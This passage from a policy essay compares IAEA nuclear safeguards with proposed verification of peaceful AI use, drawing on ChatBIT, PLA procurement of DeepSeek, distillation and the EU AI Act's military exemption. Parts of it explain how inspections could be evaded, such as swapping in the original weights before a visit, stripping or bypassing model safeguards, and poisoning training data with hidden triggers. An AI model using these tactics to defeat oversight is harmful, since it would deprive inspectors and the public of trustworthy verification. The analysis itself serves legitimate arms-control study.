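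Finally, the IAEA reaches a conclusion about the state as a whole. Its analysts map the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb. One route might be to divert used fuel, extract plutonium from it at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a secret one. The analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results and other information, such as satellite images and trade data. If they find no sign of diversion, undeclared production at declared sites or undeclared activity elsewhere, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It does so only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Because the conclusion rests on finding no evidence of cheating, its reliability depends on how thoroughly the agency searched.

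*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends copying this layered system for AI. It credits the system with finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and uncovering Iran's secret enrichment facilities in the early 2000s. The second claim is too generous, because an Iranian exile group publicly revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, before inspectors had visited it. Inspectors are better at confirming a suspicion about a particular place than at searching a whole country.

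### How much and how soon

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the IAEA sets targets for quantity and time. The quantity target, called a significant quantity, is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture, and it determines how thoroughly inspectors search. The timeliness goal determines how often they check, so that they can detect a sudden diversion before the state has turned the material into a weapon.

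| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unused fuel or chemical compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

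The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested its processes and made the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The goal for plutonium metal falls short of this standard. A state that diverted 8 kg the day after an inspection could finish making the components well before the next monthly check. It would still have to assemble the weapon, but the world would have little time to respond.

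### Most of the work is done by 20 per cent

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. At 20 per cent or above, the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched and counts it as usable in a bomb without further enrichment. Weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent, known as weapon grade, because a bomb then needs less uranium.

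Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapon grade is done by the time it reaches 20 per cent uranium-235, even though that figure looks like an early stage. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 in every 140. To reach 20 per cent, a plant has to remove about 135 of the other 139 atoms, leaving four. Removing most of those four gives weapon-grade material.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The work W needed to make an amount P of enriched product from an amount F of feed, leaving an amount T of depleted waste, is

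W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

where p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. If the plant throws away uranium at 0.3 per cent and recycles the leftovers of the later stages, a kilogram at 90 per cent takes about 193 units. The table shows how much of this work is complete at each level. The last column applies to a plant that would need a year to make one significant quantity at 90 per cent from natural uranium.

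| Enrichment | Uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235 | Share of work done | Time left to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 per cent (natural) | 140 | None | 12 months |
| 4 per cent (reactor fuel) | 25 | 74 per cent | 3 months |
| 20 per cent | 5 | 92 per cent | 4 weeks |
| 60 per cent | 1.7 | 98 per cent | 8 days |
| 90 per cent | 1.1 | All | None |

In practice, the operator would also need time to rearrange the centrifuges and then make the bomb, but the order of magnitude is still clear. A rule that banned only weapon-grade uranium would let a state stockpile uranium at 60 per cent, about a week of enrichment away. A limit has to be far below weapon grade to give useful warning.

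The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent. That limit alone would not have given much warning, since enriching uranium for reactor fuel already takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapon grade. The agreement therefore also capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium and the number of its working centrifuges. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage explains in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the aim was a breakout time, from deciding to build a weapon to having one, of around a year.

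Most of the work on the crop model likewise comes before the military fine-tuning, so a limit that applied only to finished AI weapons would also come too late to give warning. But uranium must pass through 20 per cent enrichment to reach 90, while developers can reach the same military capability by different routes.

### India's separation plan

A state that keeps part of its nuclear programme for weapons cannot receive the broader conclusion. India, which never joined the NPT, tried instead to separate the civilian part of its programme and put only that part under safeguards. In return, the United States agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade. The two countries agreed on the plan in March 2006, and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh gave parliament the full list of facilities in May.

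Separation was difficult because India's weapons work had grown out of its power programme and was, in the government's words, "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". In *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan*, the Government of India (2006) offered to place under safeguards, by 2014, 14 of the 22 thermal power reactors it was operating or building. Of these, four at Tarapur and in Rajasthan were already under safeguards, and two were being built at Kudankulam with Russian help. The other eight were Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each, four in Rajasthan and two each at Kakrapar and Narora.

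India's separation plan left eight power reactors outside safeguards. Varadarajan's *nuclear separation plan update* (2006) identified two at Kalpakkam, near Madras, and Prema's *N-separation plan tabled in Parliament* (2006) listed two 540-megawatt reactors at Tarapur and four at Kaiga. India also excluded its two fast breeders, a type of reactor that produces more plutonium than it consumes. One was operating and the other was under construction.

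The government said the share of thermal power capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 per cent. The reactors' nominal capacities add up to about 65 per cent, but Kudankulam's two large reactors account for nearly half of the safeguarded total. The count of 14 therefore overstates how much of its existing programme India was newly opening.

The rules for separating civilian from military facilities mattered as much as the numbers. India would treat a facility as civilian only if India judged it irrelevant to its weapons programme. It could exclude a site that did no military work if the site lay within a larger strategic complex, and it alone would decide which future reactors were civilian. The plan promised to close the CIRUS research reactor in 2010 and to allow safeguards at a Tarapur reprocessing plant during particular runs, or "campaigns".

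Critics in Washington objected to this discretion. The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, noted that by American and international standards, only safeguards on a country's whole nuclear programme give adequate assurance that cooperation will not help it make weapons. It also reported the view of non-proliferation experts that the types of facility under safeguards matter as well as the number, since some pose greater risks. Arms Control Today's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* observed that the plan largely followed India's position, and that Singh had named the 65 per cent figure to parliament before President Bush arrived to settle the terms. Critics also argued that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs, even if inspectors found no violations at any safeguarded reactor.

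The plan lets inspectors verify that nobody has diverted material from the listed facilities, but it provides no check on the others. A government could separate AI in the same way by declaring certain data centres civilian. The objection about uranium would apply there too, because importing chips for the civilian centres would free other chips for the army. The fuel in India's reactors at least stays in one place, whereas a model trained in a civilian data centre could run in a military one the next day.

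### Iran and the limits of inspection

Unlike India, Iran belongs to the NPT and must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited its facilities almost daily. They calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. On 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in.

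Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025 (IAEA, 2025), but Iran did not readmit them to the bombed ones. A second war began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that in September inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November, the agency still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

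In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. This is different from finding a diversion. The uranium may be under rubble or in a secret workshop, and the agency has no evidence to tell which. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the agency has also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Years of measurements became unreliable once inspectors could no longer check the seals.

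Before the strikes, few people disputed the inspectors' main findings, but Brundage notes that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Measuring uranium could not have settled that question, or whether governments should negotiate, impose sanctions or go to war. Under the agency's statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who informs the board, and the board reports it to the Security Council. Governments then decide how to respond.

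In their declaration of November 1945, which Carlson and colleagues quote, the American, British and Canadian leaders called for safeguards but warned that none could provide an "effective guarantee against production of atomic weapons by a nation bent on aggression".

How governments use inspectors' findings can also affect later inspections. Military action followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. It argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. When the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran suggested that this could turn inspectors into spies. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran has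 an obvious interest in making these arguments if it is hiding something, but even an innocent state would have some reason to make them because of the trade-off between detection and disclosure.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Several AI researchers and executives have proposed a similar agency for AI. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who have looked to the IAEA as a model. Most proposals concern dangerous AI in general rather than military use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for example, describes a regime that would attest to the amount of compute used in training, the type and size of the model, the completion of safety tests and any declared limits on deployment. Only the limits on deployment directly concern peaceful use, and confirming that a developer has declared a limit does not show that users follow it.

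*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the main technical objection, which is that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the centrifuges and isotopes that nuclear inspectors count and measure. An inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but the paper argues that someone testing an AI system's capabilities has to be as capable as the system. Without a solution, a new agency would copy the IAEA's institutions but lack the measurements that make them credible. The objection is serious for rules about capability but weaker for rules about hardware. It may be too strict even for some capabilities, since an inspector can find out whether the crop model recognises tanks by showing it photographs of tanks.

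Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, in three groups: information from the state, information from the agency's own inspections, and other information such as news reports. For each tool, she looks for a counterpart in model development and in compute, then considers how complex the counterpart would be, whether it would need several countries, who would be willing to adopt it, and whether they could do so within a year. She takes no position on whether there should be a similar agency for AI.

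The example she rates most feasible is a public version of the IAEA's open-source database. The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and company announcements twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and uses AI to rank their relevance before analysts check them. Independent researchers could build a similar database about AI without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible because developers already publish "system cards" describing their models' capabilities and risks. She gives a low rating to the hardware inventory, a confidential list of the chips and other equipment in each data centre, because it needs an authority that can demand it.

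The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how likely it is to detect cheating. In the IAEA's system, news reports and voluntary disclosures supplement compulsory accounts and inspections. An AI scheme made up only of tools that are easy to introduce would lack those compulsory measures, and a developer could leave a secret military contract out of its system card.

Krawec notes that many IAEA tools depend on measuring nuclear material, while open-source analysis and voluntary reporting do not. The next table compares the main methods on that basis. The hardware inventory and open-source entries follow her examples, and the rest are inferences from how chips and weights work.

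| IAEA method | Counterpart for chips | Counterpart for models |
|---|---|---|
| Declared inventory | Hardware inventory | A list of models, but not of every copy |
| Material balance | Deliveries compared with chips on site | None, because copying leaves the original in place |
| Measurement of isotopes | None that shows purpose | Capability tests, with no agreed unit |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on equipment | Partial, since a copy can leave over a network |
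| Environmental samples | None | None |
| Open-source information | Trade records and satellite images | Papers, announcements and system cards |

The methods that carry over best concern hardware. Brundage thinks the analogy is better than many people allow because the supply of computing power is easier to monitor than the supply of nuclear technology. He points out that there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The comparison is a little unfair, since nuclear powers are states that already have the weapon, not suppliers of its ingredients, but his underlying point is sound because an inspectorate could start from a few factories, while uranium is mined in many countries. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023)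 also concludes that, with enough preparation, hardware-based verification would mainly face problems that nuclear arms control overcame.

Brundage argues that an AI agency would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. It could then assure rivals that everyone was meeting minimum standards of safety and security. He thinks this is possible because most governments agree on some dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. Verifying peaceful use is harder for such an agency, because the leading military powers want AI for their armed forces and have no comparable shared interest in forbidding its military use.

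Brundage also acknowledges a "last mile" problem. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres, but the top hundred would be much harder and the top thousand harder still. They might not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. Some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds, whereas the 2015 agreement with Iran sought a year of warning. Brundage hopes trustworthy AI auditors may eventually be fast enough to help, though he says nobody knows how feasible this is. The auditors would also need the owner's permission to enter, which Iran has refused to human inspectors.

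## Adapting a civilian model for military use

The crop model is invented, but in June 2024 six Chinese researchers described a real conversion of the same kind. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had built a model called ChatBIT by taking a language model that Meta, the American owner of Facebook, lets anyone download and training it further for military intelligence work.

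*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article published that November, reports on a paper about ChatBIT. The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue, so that it could process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. (The article calls the original model Llama 2 but dates it to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, so the exact version is unclear.) The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the army was using the model.

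Meta's licence prohibited military use, and a company director told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. Meta had few ways to enforce this because Llama is an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do. ChatBIT was not the only case. Two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming from the air, and another paper described police using Llama to sift large amounts of data.

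Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the ChatBIT team had achieved much. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean", since developers train most such models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta had an interest in playing the story down, but no outsider had tested ChatBIT, so her doubt was reasonable. The small number is still bad news for inspectors, because it means the conversion took very little work.

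A common rule of thumb gives the compute C, in arithmetic operations, for training a model with N weights on D tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

If each record had 500 tokens, which is a guess, and the researchers ran through the records once, the fine-tuning would have taken about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. A single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, could do this in about nine hours at 40 per cent of its rated speed. Training a model of that size from scratch on a trillion tokens takes about 20,000 times as many operations. Even if the researchers made ten passes through the data, monitoring the building's electricity use would not have revealed the fine-tuning.

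### From Llama to DeepSeek

By 2025 PLA buyers were asking for Chinese models. A Reuters investigation that TechCentral republished in October 2025 found DeepSeek's models in a dozen PLA tenders from that year, and Alibaba's Qwen in one. The arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle, the P60, that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with other drones and light aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify that claim, or establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents.

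A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China presented more procurement records in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises them. In October 2024 a military buyer wanted GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on an office network where staff could adapt it. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. In a notice dated 10 July, the military specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a set of computers on which personnel practise, and wanted it to support "intelligent attack". The committees did not identify any live operation that had used the model.

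The January tender suggests that the army regards the model as replaceable. If a command system can run either DeepSeek or Qwen, a rule barring only one of them would achieve little.

In the latest cases, developers did not need a copy of the civilian model's weights. They used distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a large model's answers. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that researchers linked to the PLA widely use the technique. In one paper, members of PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They therefore used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries for use entirely inside military networks. An inventory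 of copies of OpenAI's weights would not have detected this, because the weights never left the company's servers.

An AI data executive quoted by MyJoyOnline says that distillation transfers "selected capabilities" and that the copy remains weaker than the original. A weaker copy may still be enough for a military user. A 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology describes using distillation to shrink an image-processing model enough to fit on a drone, where it could support navigation and targeting after the radio link was cut.

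Most of this evidence is Chinese, partly because the PLA publishes many of its tenders and American analysts read them. Three researchers at Georgetown University worked through several thousand of these tenders, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Other armed forces also adapt civilian models. In Ukraine, computer-vision software scans drone footage to track Russian troops, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023). In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) write that commercial AI laboratories are working with armed forces to fine-tune their models on military data. They also cite a proposal to use images generated by OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield.

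### What changes at each step

Adapting a general model for military use usually takes four steps, though a user can skip some or reorder them. The table shows what each step changes and what an outsider might notice. The times are rough estimates for a team that has kept its earlier versions.

| Step | Physical change | What an outsider might see | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on military data | The weights change, but the file usually stays the same size | Research papers and contracts for labelling data | Minutes, by restoring the original file |
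| Removing or relaxing model safeguards | The weights change, or the operator turns off a separate filter | Different answers to test questions, if the outsider can ask any | Seconds for a filter; hours or days to train refusals back in |
| Connecting sensors and command software | New radios, cables and interface programs; the weights may not change | Tenders, patents, trials and vehicles on display | Minutes to disconnect; much longer to remove the equipment |
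| Deployment on a closed network | A copy moves to isolated servers or to a chip in a vehicle | Purchases of servers; the supplier sees no use at all | Minutes to delete one copy; nobody can confirm that it was the last |

The first two steps are the hardest to detect and among the quickest to undo. IAEA inspectors may have to give a day's notice before visiting some sites, which is acceptable because a state cannot dismantle a centrifuge hall overnight. With the same notice, an army could reinstall the original weights on every server in a building, show them to the inspectors, and restore the military version after the inspectors left.

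Models have two main kinds of safeguards. Developers train some into the weights so that the model declines certain requests, while others are separate programs that screen the user's questions and the model's answers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained safeguards, and can weaken them with further training. Khlaaf and colleagues write that carefully worded requests can bypass either kind. A distilled model may never have had safeguards, and Anthropic told Reuters that distillation could carry sensitive capabilities into models outside Anthropic's control. Many military applications involve no refusal training to remove, because a model that marks vehicles in images doesn't need it.

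Connecting a model to sensors and command software leaves the most evidence, because engineers have to fit the model to particular equipment. The work also involves contractors and trials, and companies sometimes advertise it, as Norinco did with the P60. But a public display shows only that a manufacturer has connected a model to a vehicle once, not how many vehicles have it or what they do in the field.

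Once a copy of a model is on a closed network, the supplier can no longer update it, monitor its use or withdraw it. Use is difficult to track even without a closed network. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Military use would probably be harder to track because an army, unlike these businesses, has a particular reason to hide it.

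An inspector with access to a model's files could at least discover where it came from. In March 2026, the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched a model billed as the largest in Japan. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Anyone can edit a configuration file. Comparing a model's weights with those of known models should be harder to defeat, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Such a test could have shown that ChatBIT descended from Llama, but not what ChatBIT was for, since Rakuten's model and a PLA command system may share the same ancestor.

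*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors solved a similar problem with missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Model weights emit no such signal. Researchers are trying to examine a model's internal structure to work out what it has learned, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

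### One model, two products

An inspector may also find that two products share one set of weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 as the same model with different safeguards. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so its answers to ordinary customers do not show everything the model can do.

If the crop company worked this way, it would run one model on its servers. A filter would block any question about vehicles from farmers' accounts but not from the army's. An inspector who examined the weights would find one model capable of both jobs. To check that its use was peaceful, she would need to know which filters applied to which accounts, who held the accounts, and whether anyone had changed the settings since her last visit.

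A company that hosts a model can see how customers use it, which is the main advantage of hosted models over downloadable ones. According to Boulanin and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that criminals had used Claude to plan and run parts of ransomware attacks, including choosing which data to steal and how much to demand. Meta could not have monitored the ChatBIT team in this way, because the team used a downloaded model. A supplier that can see misuse can also close the account within minutes. But an outside inspector would depend on the supplier's records, and a government that wanted to keep its use secret could require the supplier to run a separate copy on a closed network.

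A less restricted version of a model may still be civilian. A bank's security staff and a military cyber unit might want the same help finding software flaws, while the public version would be enough for an army's payroll office. Suppliers set access levels by how much they trust customers with a dangerous skill, so these levels give only indirect evidence of non-military use.

### Four candidate lines for weapon-grade AI

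Proposals for an AI equivalent of weapon-grade uranium could draw the line at training compute, measured capability, training data or connection to a weapon.

The main advantage of using training compute as a threshold is that a government can apply it early, because developers know roughly how much processing a large training run will need before they start it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models that used more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Khlaaf and colleagues object that compute is a poor measure of ability, since others have built equally capable replicas of large models with much less. This objection may be too harsh for general models, because the best ones at any given time have mostly been among the largest, but it is strong for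 weapons. By the rule of thumb above, training Llama's 13-billion-weight version took roughly 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the general threshold, and turning it into ChatBIT added almost none. The crop drone would fall even further below the threshold. The models above it would include the largest general assistants, which students and office workers use every day.

Testing for dangerous capabilities works better for small models, because it does not matter how the developer obtained the ability. It works best for skills that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as designing a nerve agent, but medicine needs some of the same skills. The Ploughshares Monitor describes an experiment in which an AI model for discovering drugs suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. A strict limit on that capability would also restrict the pharmaceutical industry, and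 a similar limit on cyber skills would restrict the people who defend hospitals and banks from attack.

Capability tests would also miss much of what armies do with AI. Khlaaf and colleagues criticise the policy debate for concentrating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglecting intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Their examples include Gospel and Lavender, systems that Israel used to help choose targets in Gaza. These do not rely on large general models, and sorting personal records or recognising a truck would not look dangerous in a test. The result also depends on whether testers examine the model with its filters on or off. They would have to switch them off, since the owner could do the same after the test.

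Khlaaf and colleagues would look at the training data instead. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary chips and software and differ in what they have learned. This fits the crop example, where labelled pictures of armoured vehicles were the clearest sign of a military purpose. American export law already covers some military information, so a government could extend existing rules to data sets for targeting or surveillance. An inspector could also use a membership attack, which their paper describes as a security risk. In this attack, someone who can only question a model tries to work out whether a particular item was in its training data. An inspector could test a suspect model with known military photographs, but she would have to guess which ones to try, and the result would be a probability.

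A ban on military data would still not cover a model that learned a military skill from civilian data, such as one that learned to find trucks from pictures of tractors. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that commercial models learn from personal information that companies gathered for advertising and search, and that the same information can help an army find people. They call this problem "likely existential" for attempts to restrict the data behind commercial models. The ban would also restrict charities that train models to find landmines, as well as historians and journalists who work with pictures of war.

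A rule that counts an AI system as a weapon only when it is connected to one would come closest to what most people mean by the word. The Chemical Weapons Convention draws a similar line for chlorine. The rule would leave almost all civilian development alone, and inspectors could look for the physical connection. But it would miss ChatBIT, along with most systems that analyse intelligence or advise commanders, because a person stands between them and the weapon. Extending it to anything that informs an attack would bring in weather forecasts and digital maps. A rule based on connection would also give very little warning, since an army could do all the other work in advance and connect the system on the day it went to war.

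None of the four is a good substitute for enrichment, but one agreement could use them for different purposes. A compute threshold could determine which developers have to file reports, and connection could determine what the agreement forbids. Training data seems more useful as evidence than as a limit. An unexplained folder of labelled tank images would justify further questions, which a developer with a legitimate use for them, such as a mine-clearing charity, could answer.

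### Separate models for the armed forces

Another approach is to develop military AI separately from commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that this separation may be necessary, and that developers may also need to keep personal data out of commercial models. They are concerned that rivals can use this data for surveillance and targeting, and that commercial models may be unsafe for the armies that adopt them.

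The security concern is a lack of traceability. Military engineering requires a record of where every component came from, but nobody has a full record of the data and labour behind a commercial model. Commercial developers gather text and images from the open web and hire workers around the world to label data and score answers. An enemy could plant misleading examples on websites that developers are likely to copy, or bribe a worker to give bad scores. The model might then work normally until it met a particular trigger, and the army could not rule this out. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

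They ask governments to assess whether military models built without commercial sources are possible, more accurate and better at protecting secrets. They do not claim that separation would solve the problem, and concede that such models would still make mistakes and that an enemy who could observe the models' outputs might still extract information from them. Their other recommendations, such as removing personal data from commercial training sets and limiting its sale, do not depend on separate models.

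The most obvious objection to an army training its own model is cost. By the ChatBIT calculation, fine-tuning someone else's model took about 1/20,000 of the compute for training from scratch. To train a leading model, an army would have to pay for thousands of chips as well as the engineers and data. Only a few governments could afford this, and smaller ones would probably continue to adapt whatever they could download.

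The objection about quality is much weaker for narrow tasks than for general language models. A language model learns grammar, geography and much else from trillions of tokens, and no army has that much text of its own with a complete record of its origin. Filling the gap from the web would bring back the traceability problem that separation was meant to solve. But Khlaaf and colleagues note that models built for one purpose can outperform general ones at it. An army could plausibly train a vehicle detector on its own photographs, for example.

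Separate development would also be slow. Chinese laboratories release capable open-weight models every few months, according to Homeland Security News Wire, so a military model that took two years to build could be several generations behind when it entered service. The Decoder reports that many PLA tenders set short deadlines because the army prefers quick, cheap experiments with the technology it already has. Even a government that accepted the security argument would worry about falling behind if it separated its models and its rival did not. As a compromise, Unit 96941 kept its network separate but trained its model on the answers of a commercial one. This protects some secrets, but it leaves the military model dependent on data whose origin the army cannot trace.

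### Whether separation would help inspectors

If two rivals agreed to separate their military models from their civilian ones, the civilian ones would be easier to check. Today, an inspector who finds a defence ministry among a company's customers learns little, since the ministry may be using the model to write letters. If the armed forces had promised to use only their own models, a military account or a folder of labelled tank images at a civilian company would be evidence of a breach. Governments would also have less reason to keep inspectors out, because a visit to a civilian data centre would be less likely to expose military work. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, separation would make civilian AI more distinguishable and less integrated with the armed forces.

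The military half would be about as closed to inspectors as the reactors India kept outside safeguards. An army could also copy a civilian model onto its own network in minutes, and the civilian company's records might show only an ordinary download. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare the military weights with those of known civilian models, so they would need access to the files the army most wants to protect. In principle, a device that both sides trusted could make the comparison and report only whether the two were related. Distillation would probably defeat it, because it trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers without copying its weights.

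Separation would therefore help to verify that a declared civilian system had stayed civilian, but would do little to show that a military system had no civilian origins. It could also make a ban on certain AI weapons harder to verify, because an army that built its own models in secret would have less need to publish papers or tenders that reveal its work. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT from a paper its creators published, and about the cyber range from a PLA tender that named DeepSeek.

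## Laws that cover civilian AI and exempt military AI

Legislators have separated civilian from military AI in law, although companies and armies often use the same models. The most detailed example is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which treats AI much as older EU laws treat lifts or toys. A system that could seriously endanger people's health, safety or rights must meet certain standards before a company may sell it, and national authorities can ask for the paperwork afterwards.

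Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems in so far as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers both ministries and private contractors. Recital 24, an explanatory paragraph without binding force of its own, explains the effect of "exclusively". A system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. Anyone who uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, must make sure it complies. An army's own use of a civilian system is exempt.

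The exemption therefore depends on purpose, not on who the user is. The recital gives humanitarian work as an example of a purpose that the Act covers, so soldiers who used a military model to find flood survivors might bring it under the Act for as long as they used it that way. ECNL (2022), a European civil society law group, had complained that an early draft did not make clear whether it covered systems that companies built on their own initiative to sell to armies, or whether "military" included peacekeeping. The final text exempts the companies' systems but still does not mention peacekeeping.

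### From army to border agency and back

Suppose a company builds a model for an army to find people and vehicles in pictures from surveillance drones. It later sells the model to an EU country's border agency. After two years, the army takes over the version the agency has been using.

As long as the army is the only customer, the Act imposes no duties on the company for this system. The company does not have to register it, and a civilian inspector has no right under the Act to see its documents. Only the company and the army need to know that the system exists, along with the army's lawyers if it becomes part of a weapon. If the company built the system on a general-purpose model that is also on the civilian market, that model's developer must still keep documentation, including its acceptable use policy. An inspector who read the policy would learn what the developer permits, but not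 who has the model.

The sale to the border agency brings the system under the Act. The Act lists detecting or identifying people in border control as a high-risk use, though a version that only counted lorries would probably not qualify. For the border system, the company must manage risks, document where the training data came from, build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system, and register it in an EU database. The company can certify its own compliance without an outside assessor. The agency must assess the system's effects on people's rights before using it and keep the logs for at least six months. It must not use the system if it finds that the company has not registered it.

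The inspector in this case would normally come from the national data-protection authority. She could demand the technical documentation, the logs, and the data used to train and test the model, and as a last resort the source code. The public would see much less, because border systems are listed in a restricted section of the database.

These powers could expose military secrets, because the training data include the army's drone footage. The company and the agency would therefore have a reason to argue that the system serves national security and is still exempt. Verfassungsblog, a legal site, points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act covers, and that the exemption fits poorly with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020, for example, the court held that EU law still applied when a government ordered telecoms companies to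 hand over data for national security. A court might reject the company's argument, but somebody would first have to learn of the system and bring a case.

Border systems are also hard to classify in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Roborder, an EU border-protection project that would fly drones in swarms, as a military application alongside Chinese and Russian swarms. Under the Act, however, border control is a civilian purpose. In countries where soldiers guard the border, the same patrol might serve both civilian and military purposes.

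Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed those for border systems to December 2027. If the agency bought the system before then and nobody significantly changed its design, the deadline would be August 2030.

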